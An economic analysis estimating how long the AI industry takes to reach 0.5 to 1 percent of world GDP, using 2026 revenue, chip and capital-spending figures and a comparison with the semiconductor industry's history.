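# How long the AI industry takes to reach 0.5 to 1 percent of world GDP

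## What would it mean for AI to be 0.5 or 1 percent of world GDP?

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry includes model developers, which are firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train general AI models and sell access to them. It also includes the firms that build applications on those models, and the cloud companies and chipmakers that supply the computing power. At the start of the 2020s the model developers were a few small firms with little revenue. Their sales have since multiplied from year to year, and people who study the industry disagree about how long that can continue.

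A large but ordinary industry makes up roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of world gross domestic product (GDP). Using that size as a threshold makes it easier to judge the disagreement over how fast AI will grow. Some expect AI to take a decade or two to grow from a handful of small firms to that size, as most earlier industries did. Others expect it to take only a few years, because AI revenue has been multiplying annually.

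If the industry takes fifteen years to reach this size, a government can pass a law, see how it works and amend it, and a power company can plan and build the plants that data centres need. Researchers can study several generations of widely used systems before the industry is large. If it takes three years, much of that work has to start before anyone knows whether the growth will last.

The question also bears on an older debate about whether AI takeoff will be slow or fast. In a slow takeoff, AI has very large economic effects for years before it becomes powerful enough to transform the economy. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from modest economic effects to transforming the world with little in between. An AI industry that reached 1 percent of world GDP in three years could still be part of a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed is usually judged by the growth of the whole economy. A takeoff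 counts as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

### The thresholds in dollars

World GDP is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year, excluding whatever firms buy from one another and use up in production. In its October 2026 outlook, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts world GDP above $128 trillion for 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of the IMF's country forecasts. Half a percent of that is about $640 billion, and 1 percent is about $1.28 trillion.

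These thresholds change as the IMF revises its forecasts. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) forecast world GDP of $123.6 trillion for 2026, and its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published a year later in April, forecast $126.3 trillion. The revision alone raised the half-percent threshold for 2026 from about $618 billion to $632 billion. The dollar total also depends on currencies, because the IMF adds up national economies at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes a total at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. That total was $222.8 trillion for 2026 in the April tables, which would raise the thresholds to about $1.1 trillion and $2.2 trillion. Market exchange rates are the better choice for an industry whose products trade across borders, and every share below uses them unless stated otherwise.

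### Revenue, value added and double counting

Companies announce their revenue, which is what they take in from customers over some period, before paying any costs. Dividing revenue by GDP compares two different quantities, because GDP is a sum of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. The World Bank's definition, which accompanies FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis), describes GDP as the gross value added of all resident producers, plus product taxes and minus subsidies.

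A short chain of payments shows the difference between sales and value added. A customer pays an application firm $100 for a tool that drafts contracts. The application firm pays a model developer $60 for the model behind the tool, and the model developer pays a cloud firm $40 for the computers that run it. The three firms report sales of $100, $60 and $40, or $200 in total, although only $100 came from outside the chain. If we ignore the cloud firm's own purchases, value added is $40 for the application firm, $20 for the model developer and $40 for the cloud firm, which adds up to the $100 the customer paid.

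Total sales can also change without any change in output. If the application firm bought the model developer, the $60 payment between them would become an internal transfer, and the chain's total sales would fall from $200 to $140. Value added would stay at $100. This matters in practice because AI firms often invest in one another, buy one another and sell to one another.

Many of the published figures are run rates, meaning the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A fast-growing firm's run rate is well above the revenue it booked over the past year. If a firm earns $1 billion in January and grows by 10 percent a month, roughly tripling in a year, it books about $21 billion by the end of December, but its December run rate is about $34 billion. GDP covers output over the whole year, so comparing it with a run rate would make an industry growing at this pace look about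 60 percent larger than it was that year. If growth continued, the same run rate would underestimate the following year's revenue.

### Why chips count before anyone pays for their output

The cloud firm in the chain buys electricity and chips, and national accounts treat the two purchases differently. The firm uses up the electricity, so statisticians subtract the cost of electricity from the firm's sales to find value added. Chips last for several years, so spending on them, like spending on buildings and power equipment, is capital expenditure. National accounts count it as investment, which is one of the final uses of output, along with household consumption and government spending. A new chip therefore enters GDP in the year the data centre's owner buys it.

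Suppose a cloud firm buys chips for $90 in one year, and households pay $40 a year for the chips' output over the next three years, after which the chips are worthless. GDP includes $90 in the first year, before households have paid anything, and $40 in each of the next three. The total is $210, though households paid only $120. The extra $90 is the chips' depreciation, which GDP does not deduct, according to the notes to FRED's series. If households never buy the output, the first year's GDP still includes the $90.

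Much of the AI spending in 2026 is investment in infrastructure. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF attributed a slight improvement in its growth forecasts largely to continued investment in AI infrastructure. The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said one of the main risks is that investors might reassess AI's profitability, which would cause investment and asset prices to fall. This risk exists because companies are building this infrastructure before they have the sales meant to pay for it.

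### Three measures of AI's share

The sales measure is what customers pay for AI models and services, as a share of world GDP. In the chain above, sales are the $100 that the customer pays. Adding up every firm's revenue would give $200, and counting only the model developer's revenue would give $60. Revenue figures for model developers are the easiest to find, but they are a reasonable stand-in for the sales measure only if one accounts for what they leave out (the application firm's margin) and what they may count twice (one developer's sales to another).

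The value-added measure adds up the value added by all firms that supply AI, including chipmakers and data centres. It is higher than the sales measure when the industry is building heavily, because it counts chipmakers' output before any user of AI has paid for it. It excludes electricity suppliers and construction firms unless one chooses to count them as AI suppliers too. That choice is a matter of judgement, and including them makes the measured industry larger.

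The investment measure is capital expenditure on AI as a share of world GDP. It responds fastest to expectations, so it is the most likely to pass 0.5 percent early. Adding it to the value-added measure would double count, because most of a chipmaker's value added in this industry is already another firm's capital expenditure. The sales measure is the closest of the three to what people ordinarily mean by the size of an industry, and it rises only when someone pays for the product. If investment passed 0.5 percent while sales lagged far behind, that would show that investors believe in the industry, which is weaker than showing that customers will pay for its products.

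On any of these measures, AI's share of GDP differs from the amount it adds to GDP. If the customer in the chain is a law firm, the $100 it pays is a business cost, and the firm's value added falls by $100 unless it charges clients more or saves on something else. AI could grow to 1 percent of world GDP by taking over spending that used to go to other suppliers, while total output hardly changed. Conversely, a free chatbot adds nothing to sales, however much people value it.

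Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, makes a deeper version of this point in an interview with Epoch AI, an AI research group. Real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for price changes, reduces growth in all goods to a single number, and Trammell argues that no single number can do this faithfully when new kinds of goods appear. He imagines a horse-herding society whose only consumption good is the horse. Ten horses count as twice the consumption of five, so real GDP grows without limit as the herd grows, but perhaps no number of horses would be worth as much to their owner as what a middle-class American consumes today. AI's share of GDP in a single year avoids part of this problem because it compares dollars at the same year's prices. But the share still measures only spending, so if the price of AI work fell tenfold and use rose tenfold, it would not change.

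### National and world shares

Much reporting on AI's share of the economy is about the United States, so its percentages must be converted before they can be compared with shares of world GDP. Voronoi puts US GDP for 2026 at $32.64 trillion, about a quarter of the world total. AI spending of $640 billion would be 0.5 percent of world GDP, or about 2 percent of US GDP if all of it took place in the United States. If AI is 1 percent of the US economy, that is about 0.25 percent of world GDP, not counting AI spending in other countries.

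Trade complicates national figures further. When an American company buys $100 of chips from South Korea, US investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $100 of imports, so US GDP does not change. Korean GDP rises by $100, less whatever Korean firms imported to make the chips. The IMF's October forecasts follow this pattern. Khaleej Times reports that the large import content of AI investment offsets its boost to US growth, while forecasts rose for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel, so the $100 counts once, wherever the factory is.

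### How long growth takes

An industry that starts with sales S and multiplies them by a factor g every year has sales of S × g^T after T years. Setting that equal to a target and taking natural logarithms gives the time needed:

T = ln(target / start) / ln(g)

Half a percent of world GDP is roughly $600 billion (about $590 billion in 2025 and $640 billion in 2026). To reach that from $1 billion, the scale of a few small firms, the AI industry has to grow 600-fold. This takes about 24 years at 30 percent a year, which is fast for an established business. It takes about 9 years if the industry doubles every year, 6 if it triples, and 3 if it grows tenfold.

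The target does not stand still, however, because world GDP grows too. The IMF forecasts of April have it rising from $126.3 trillion in 2026 to $158.4 trillion in 2031, or about 4.6 percent a year in current dollars, inflation included. By 2031 the half-percent line would be near $790 billion. If GDP grows at a yearly rate n, the industry's share multiplies each year by g / (1 + n) instead of g, and the formula becomes:

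T = ln(target / start) / ln(g / (1 + n))

The target here is 0.5 or 1 percent of today's world GDP. The table applies both versions to a starting value of $1 billion, on the assumption that GDP growth stays at 4.6 percent after 2031.

| Yearly growth factor | Years to $600 billion, GDP fixed | Years to 0.5 percent, GDP growing | Years to 1 percent, GDP growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 24.4 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
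| 1.5 | 15.8 | 17.7 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The correction adds five years at the slowest growth rate and almost nothing at the fastest. The choice of measure has a similar effect. The same chain of payments can be counted as $60 or $200, a factor of 3.3. An error of that size in the starting figure shifts the answer by more than five years if the industry grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, but by little over one year if it triples annually. Disagreements over definitions therefore matter less than they seem to if the industry really is tripling.

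Whether the growth factor g stays constant matters far more, and in real industries it does not. An industry that triples every year for three years and then slows to 1.3 times a year needs about 18 years to grow from $1 billion to half a percent of world GDP, while steady tripling would take 6. Both sides can therefore agree on past growth and still give answers a decade apart, because they disagree about when the growth factor falls and how far. The starting point also matters. AI sales passed $1 billion some years ago, so the industry has already covered part of the distance in the table.

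The same arithmetic shows how much warning people would have. At 0.1 percent of world GDP, an industry is still small but visible to anyone who follows business news. Growing from there to 1 percent takes more than ten years if the industry multiplies by 1.3 each year, about three and a half years if it doubles, a little over two if it triples, and one if it grows tenfold. Delays in official statistics shorten that warning. FRED last updated the World Bank's series, with its figure for 2025, on 30 June 2026, a full year after the midpoint of 2025. After such a lag, an industry growing by 1.3 times a year would be 30 percent larger than the newest annual ratio shows, and one tripling each year would be three times as large.

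## How large is the AI industry now, and how fast is it growing?

In late 2026, AI sales were between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of world GDP. The value added of AI suppliers was around 0.4 percent, and investment in AI was between 0.5 and 1 percent. The measures are so far apart because data-centre owners are spending several dollars on equipment and buildings for every dollar customers pay for AI.

### Sales

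At the end of October 2026, Anthropic had an annualized revenue run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI had one of about $50 billion. Their combined total of about $131 billion is 0.10 percent of the $128 trillion that the IMF forecasts for world GDP in 2026.

Anthropic's run-rate figure comes from the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the company multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13, then adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Nobody outside the company has verified the result, and holidays can affect it. But the prospectus also reports revenue under standard accounting rules of $16.96 billion for the quarter to September, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. The run rate is from a month later, when a fast-growing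 firm's revenue should be higher, so the two figures are compatible.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because the company is private and its figures reach the public through leaks. In late September, press reports put its run rate at $70 billion. Then the Financial Times, citing documents OpenAI had shared with its backers, put the end-of-September figure close to $50 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the run rate was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI declined to comment on how it calculates the number.

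There are two accounts of the missing $20 billion. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, which CNBC gave as $68 billion, counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships to make comparison with Anthropic easier. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that investors had tried to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI, starting from $40 billion in August and adding the 70 percent growth that OpenAI later told them about. That calculation also gives $68 billion, so both accounts may describe the same number.

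A gross figure would arguably suit the sales measure better because it includes the partners' share of what customers pay. Using $68 billion for OpenAI would raise the combined run rate to $149 billion, or 0.12 percent of world GDP. If sales double every year, the difference equals about two months of growth.

Anthropic's figures for earlier dates come from its own announcements. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a run rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by September, and Willison (2026) quotes the company's figure of about $9 billion for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fits a trend to public reports, and the two year-end values for OpenAI in the table below come from that trend.

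| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | OpenAI: Epoch AI's trend. Anthropic: company statement |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion | OpenAI: public reports. Anthropic: company statement |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | OpenAI: Epoch AI's trend. Anthropic: company statement |
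| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion | OpenAI: leaked investor documents. Anthropic: Ehsan's calculation from the prospectus |
| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | OpenAI: unnamed sources. Anthropic: company statement |

Run rates overstate how much Anthropic and OpenAI sold during 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If sales continue at October's pace, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion. If OpenAI's run rate climbed steadily from $20 billion to $50 billion by September and then stayed there, its revenue for the year will be a little under $40 billion. Together, that would be roughly $90 billion, or 0.07 percent of world GDP.

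The equivalent total for 2025 was under $18 billion. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), which takes the figure from the prospectus. OpenAI booked $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the figure from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The two firms' combined booked sales have therefore grown about fivefold in a year.

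Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI market includes Google, Microsoft and Chinese developers, which also sell models and services, and application firms, which charge their customers more than they pay for the underlying models. Cloud revenue is a poor guide to how much these other sellers add. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter, 39 percent more than a year earlier. The increase is about $52 billion at an annual rate. Even if all of it came from AI, part of it is Anthropic's spending on computing, so adding it to Anthropic's own sales would count the same money twice. Ehsan notes that Amazon does not say how much of AWS's revenue comes from Anthropic.

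Anthropic's figure contains a smaller overlap. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI laboratories that trained their models on the output of Anthropic's models. The sales measure should exclude sales to those laboratories.

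Measured by sales, AI is still well below 0.5 percent of world GDP. If all the other sellers together sold as much to outside customers as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, total AI sales would be about $260 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of world GDP. The conclusion does not depend on that assumption, because the others would need sales of about $510 billion a year for AI to reach 0.5 percent. By comparison, all of AWS, including everything unrelated to AI, sells at a rate of $184 billion a year.

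### Value added

No statistical office publishes the value added of AI suppliers, but company accounts allow a rough estimate. Chips are the largest item. Nvidia, whose processors run much of the world's AI, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier and 21 percent from $89 billion in the previous quarter.

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8 percent. Multiplying its data-centre revenue by that margin gives value added of $80 billion for the quarter. This is probably a little high, because some of Nvidia's research and office costs are purchases from other firms. The data-centre share of its operating income gives $72 billion, which is too low, because operating income excludes the wages Nvidia pays. At an annual rate, the two estimates are about $320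 billion and $290 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business therefore adds value equal to almost 0.25 percent of world GDP.

Most of the remaining cost of a chip goes to the firms that manufacture it and supply its memory, which are also AI suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, and that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase in these commitments. If we include the value added by all of Nvidia's direct and indirect suppliers, we count the chip's full price, and the total is $430 billion at an annual rate, or 0.34 percent of world GDP.

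Anthropic earned $1.70 in sales for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. About $10 billion of its $17 billion in sales therefore went to its computing suppliers, which leaves at most $7 billion as Anthropic's own value added.

OpenAI's value added may well have been negative in 2025. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is more than the $13 billion OpenAI received from all its customers. Its value added in the national accounts would be higher if statisticians treated model training as investment, as they do with much other software. OpenAI's shortfall does not distort the industry total, because its payments to Microsoft count as Microsoft's income. The combined value added of developers and cloud firms is what outside customers paid them, minus electricity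 and other purchases from outside the industry.

The estimate is therefore about $560 billion at an annual rate, or 0.44 percent of world GDP, made up of $430 billion for Nvidia's chips and $131 billion for the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic. Subtracting electricity would lower the estimate, while including other chipmakers and other sellers of AI services would raise it. Other chipmakers' sales are not negligible. For example, AI Central describes a $63 billion financing vehicle that will buy AI processors from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Another $80 billion a year from other chipmakers and AI service sellers would bring the total to 0.5 percent.

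A full-year estimate is lower, for the same reason that booked sales are lower than run rates. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the twelve months to October was about $330 billion, assuming steady growth in the two quarters between last autumn's figure and this summer's. Adding $90 billion of booked AI sales brings the total to $420 billion, or 0.33 percent of world GDP. The choice of period greatly affects the estimate because chip sales are growing so quickly. One more quarter of 21 percent growth would take the annual rate past 0.5 percent of world GDP, even without counting other chipmakers. But chips make up more than three-quarters of the estimate, and that part would shrink as soon as data-centre owners bought fewer chips.

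### Investment

The four largest US spenders expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, or 0.56 to 0.58 percent of world GDP. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives their latest guidance as $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. A full year at that pace would come to about 0.65 percent of world GDP.

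Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If these other uses take more than about 12 percent of the total, the four firms' AI investment for 2026 falls below half a percent of world GDP. But other companies also invest in AI. Tom's Hardware splits Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud firms and $47.5 billion from smaller cloud firms and other buyers. This second group is therefore spending $190 billion a year on Nvidia's chips alone. With those purchases included, AI investment exceeds half a percent of world GDP even if a quarter of the four firms' spending is unrelated to AI.

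On this measure, the industry may reach the upper threshold of 1 percent in a year or two. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be about 0.87 percent of world GDP. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres that year. If Bank of America's estimate does not include SpaceX, the two together would exceed 1 percent.

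The $730 billion of spending does not measure the AI industry's output, because a large part of it is on the same chips that the value-added estimate has already counted. The rest goes to builders, makers of power and cooling equipment, and other firms that few people would call AI companies. The money also comes mostly from older businesses. According to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four firms invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while all their operations, including advertising, online retail and office software, generated $498 billion of cash. A year earlier, the same firms had $144 billion left over after investing.

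Long-term contracts can overstate the industry's current size. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The total equals 0.7 percent of one year's world GDP, but the payments run as far as 2045, and Observer puts the amount due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion. Adding the commitments to capital expenditure would also count much of the same equipment twice, because the payments will be revenue for cloud firms and chip suppliers, many of which are building the data centres now.

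### How fast sales are growing

The most careful published estimate of OpenAI's growth is Epoch AI's, from October 2025. Epoch AI compared two models of the revenue data, one with a constant growth rate and one in which the rate changes once, using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The second model, with the change at the end of 2023, scored better. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year from March to December 2023, and 3.2 times a year from then until August 2025.

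The growth estimate for 2023 is much less certain than the one for the later period. Refitting the model to 5,000 random resamples of the data gave a 90 percent interval of 9.5 to 20 times a year for 2023 and 3.0 to 3.4 times a year for the later period. Resampling cannot correct for an error that runs through all the data, which come from executives' statements, press releases and news reports. Firms also do not all calculate annualised revenue in the same way.

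OpenAI's later figures matched the trend at first, then fell below it. Starting from $13 billion in August 2025, growth of 3.2 times a year leads to about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, which matches the leaked documents. By the end of November the trend leads to $61 billion, but OpenAI was still at about $50 billion. The lower end of the interval would have given $56 billion. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* calculates from the reported shortfall that OpenAI's own target for the end of the year was around $62 billion, so the company seems to have expected growth close to the old trend.

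Two months without growth could be a pause. Forlini partly attributes the plateau to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and describes growing competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Customers who switch from OpenAI to Anthropic at the same price don't change the industry's total sales, but those who switch to a cheaper model, such as Amazon's new open one, reduce them.

Anthropic has grown much faster than OpenAI. Its annual revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, which is 9-fold growth followed by 12-fold growth. Revenue of $53 billion in 2026 would mean growing almost 12-fold again.

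Anthropic's growth has slowed during 2026, though. Its run rate rose more than fivefold in under five months, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May. It then reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July and $81 billion by the end of October. That last rise was 25 percent in three months, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 2.4 over a year. Growth in the quarterly accounts was higher, at 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, because they compare averages and so still include much of the surge in late spring and early summer. Growth also picked up in October, when the run rate rose 14 percent, compared with only 9 percent in August and September combined. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

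The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled in 2025, then grew by a factor of 4.5 in the first ten months of 2026. In October it rose by 8 percent, equivalent to a factor of 2.6 a year. One month is weak evidence, but Anthropic's growth over the last three months suggests a similar rate, and OpenAI's run rate did not grow in November. Growth by a factor of 2 to 3 a year therefore describes the industry in late 2026 better than the fourfold or fivefold growth of the past year.

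### The distance left

Sales have to grow 4.6-fold from $131 billion to reach $600 billion, and 9.2-fold to reach $1.2 trillion. The table below shows how long this takes at four constant growth rates. It also shows how long sales take to reach 0.5 and 1 percent of world GDP, thresholds that start at $640 billion and $1.28 trillion in 2026 and rise by 4.6 percent a year.

| Yearly growth factor | Years to $600 billion | Years to $1.2 trillion | Years to 0.5 percent, GDP growing | Years to 1 percent, GDP growing |
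|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 10.5 |

If the AI industry's annual revenue run rate triples every year from the end of October 2026, it passes 0.5 percent of world GDP in spring 2028. If it doubles every year, it passes that level in early 2029. If it grows 30 percent a year, it passes 0.5 percent in early 2034 and 1 percent in 2037. Sales over a full year reach the same levels about six months later than the run rate.

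Including the other sellers would make all the dates earlier. If total AI sales are already $260 billion, the dates come about eight months sooner with sales tripling every year, a little over a year sooner with sales doubling, and more than three years sooner with sales growing 30 percent a year.

PYMNTS reports that Anthropic is targeting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. To reach that, its revenue would have to nearly double each year from about $53 billion in 2026. It would then equal about 0.14 percent of world GDP. For the industry's revenue to reach 0.5 percent that year, all other sellers together would need another $500 billion from outside customers.

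## How long did earlier industries take to become that large?

Sales of the semiconductor industry, which makes computer chips, took about four decades to grow from 0.01 percent of world GDP to 0.5 percent. That share soon fell, and in 2019 it was about the same as in 1995. It should pass 1 percent for the first time in 2026, mainly because of spending on AI.

Chips are a useful comparison for AI because a few firms started the industry, almost every other industry now uses chips, and sales estimates go back to 1957. They show how much the answer depends on the start and end points chosen. But finding a typical time would require the same calculation for other industries, such as railways, electricity supply, motor vehicles, personal computers, smartphones and online advertising. Railways would need national GDP figures, because the World Bank's world series starts in 1960.

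### Chip sales since 1957

The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* puts the world semiconductor market at $100 million in 1957, $1 billion in 1964 and $10 billion in 1979. The early figures are rough. Dataquest (1980), a market-research firm, noted that no government body, trade association or publication in the United States or Europe kept nearly complete statistics on the industry.

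The table's figures for later years are better. They come from Dataquest, the consultancy Deloitte (2021), the US Semiconductor Industry Association's factbook (SIA (2025)) and WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026). WSTS, or World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, is an organisation of chipmakers that compiles monthly sales. The 2026 figure is its forecast of 1 December, as reported in Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026). World GDP comes from FRED, except for the 2026 figure, which is the IMF's forecast.

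| Year | Chip sales | World GDP | Share | Source of the sales figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $1 billion | $1.8 trillion | 0.05% | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| 1970 | $2.4 billion | $3.0 trillion | 0.08% | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (870 billion yen, at 360 to the dollar) |
| 1979 | $10 billion | $10.2 trillion | 0.10% | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| 1986 | $31 billion | $15.3 trillion | 0.20% | Dataquest |
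| 1995 | $144 billion | $31.2 trillion | 0.46% | Published industry total |
| 2000 | $204 billion | $33.9 trillion | 0.60% | Published industry total |
| 2001 | $139 billion | $33.7 trillion | 0.41% | SIA |
| 2010 | $298 billion | $66.7 trillion | 0.45% | Published industry total |
| 2019 | $413 billion | $88.5 trillion | 0.47% | Deloitte (from 2020 sales and growth) |
| 2020 | $440 billion | $86.1 trillion | 0.51% | Deloitte |
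| 2023 | $527 billion | $107.3 trillion | 0.49% | SIA (from 2024 sales and growth) |
| 2024 | $631 billion | $111.7 trillion | 0.56% | SIA |
| 2025 | $796 billion | $118.4 trillion | 0.67% | WSTS |
| 2026 | $1,803 billion | $128 trillion | 1.41% | WSTS forecast |

Other firms build chips into their products, so these shares are somewhat higher than the industry's share of value added. The shares are comparable with the sales measure for AI.

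Before the AI boom, semiconductor sales had their fastest sustained growth in the industry's early years, at about 39 percent a year from 1957 to 1964. Over the next fifteen years sales grew tenfold, or 17 percent a year, but the industry's share of world GDP less than doubled, because high inflation helped raise world GDP in current dollars more than fivefold. The IMF now expects world GDP to grow 4.6 percent a year, much more slowly than in the 1970s, so the same sales growth would raise an industry's share faster.

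Chip sales grew sixfold as a share of world GDP between 1979 and 2000. New products had been creating demand for chips since the early 1970s. The museum's history describes calculators and watches from 1972, electronics in cars, video recorders from 1975, and then computers and telecommunications equipment. Dataquest counted about 115 start-ups in chip manufacturing between 1977 and 1984, and more than 200 companies competed in the industry by the time its sales were 0.2 percent of world GDP.

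After 2000, the semiconductor industry's share of world GDP stopped rising for almost two decades. Sales fell by about a third in 2001, when the boom in internet and telecoms companies ended. From the 2000 peak to 2024, sales grew 4.8 percent a year, slightly less than world GDP. SIA calculates a higher rate, 6.8 percent, because it starts from the low point in 2001. According to TechInsights' *How chips got to $1T*, sales of integrated circuits, which are most of the market, grew 4.4 percent a year from 1995 to 2019, a longer period that starts at neither the peak nor the trough. World GDP grew at the same rate.

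Chips improved enormously during those years, and buyers received most of the benefit through lower prices. A megabyte of memory cost $100 at the start of 1990 and about $0.003 in 2021, according to Deloitte.

### How much of the recent rise is due to AI?

Chips for AI data centres account for part of the semiconductor industry's revenue. The consultancy Creative Strategies estimates in *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* that AI chips brought in roughly 20 percent of the industry's revenue in 2024. Without them, sales that year would have been about $504 billion, or 0.45 percent of world GDP. The market-research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that AI data centres account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue in 2026. Gartner may be using a broader definition than Creative Strategies, so comparing the two percentages does not measure growth precisely. Applying Gartner's percentage to WSTS's forecast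 gives about $660 billion for AI data centres and $1,145 billion for all other uses.

By this count, chips for other uses went from 0.45 to 0.89 percent of world GDP in two years. But most of that increase comes from higher prices for memory chips, which data centres need in large quantities. In April, Gartner estimated that prices in 2026 would rise by 125 percent for DRAM, which computers use as working memory, and by 234 percent for NAND flash, which they use for storage. It expected memory revenue to be 2.9 times its 2025 level. At those prices, that revenue would mean that the amount of memory sold rose by at most 30 percent, and possibly fell.

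WSTS's December forecast shows the same concentration, with memory accounting for 79 percent of the expected increase in chip sales in 2026. Libnanews reports that WSTS attributes the memory boom to demand from AI infrastructure and to higher average prices. Sales of other products should grow much more slowly, with optoelectronic chips, which handle light, rising by 11 percent and sensors by about 1 percent, according to UDN's *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元 提早達到2030目標* (2026).

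One way to include AI's effect on prices is to assume that chips for other uses would have kept their 2024 share of 0.45 percent, much as the whole industry's share stayed flat from 1995 to 2019. Their sales in 2026 would then be about $580 billion, and AI would account for the other two-thirds of the forecast total, either directly or by making memory scarce. The estimate is crude, but without AI data centres, chips stay below 1 percent of world GDP whether or not the price effect is also removed.

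The semiconductor industry had grown no faster than the world economy for two decades, and its own forecasters did not expect sales to rise this quickly. In autumn 2024, WSTS forecast sales of $738.6 billion for 2026, a figure reproduced in SIA's factbook. By June 2026 the forecast was $1.51 trillion, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), and by December it was $1.80 trillion.

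Some of the rise may not last. Gartner says the inflation in memory prices will not be permanent, though it expects no meaningful relief until late 2027. WSTS, however, forecasts semiconductor sales of $2.6 trillion in 2027, which would be about 1.9 percent of world GDP.

### Where to start counting

Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, and several companies were making transistors by about 1952. Sales passed 0.01 percent of world GDP around 1958, judging from the museum's figures for 1957 and 1964 and from world GDP in 1960. The end date is just as hard to determine. Sales exceeded half a percent of world GDP in 2000, around 2018, and again from 2020, but they were slightly below it in 2023 and have stayed above it only since 2024.

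| Starting point | Year | Years to 0.5% (2000) | Years to 0.5%, without falling back (2024) | Years to 1% (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor announced | 1948 | 52 | 76 | 78 |
| Several firms making transistors | About 1952 | 48 | 72 | 74 |
| Sales of 0.01% of world GDP | About 1958 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
| Sales of 0.1% of world GDP | About 1979 | 21 | 45 | 47 |
| Sales of 0.2% of world GDP | 1986 | 14 | 38 | 40 |

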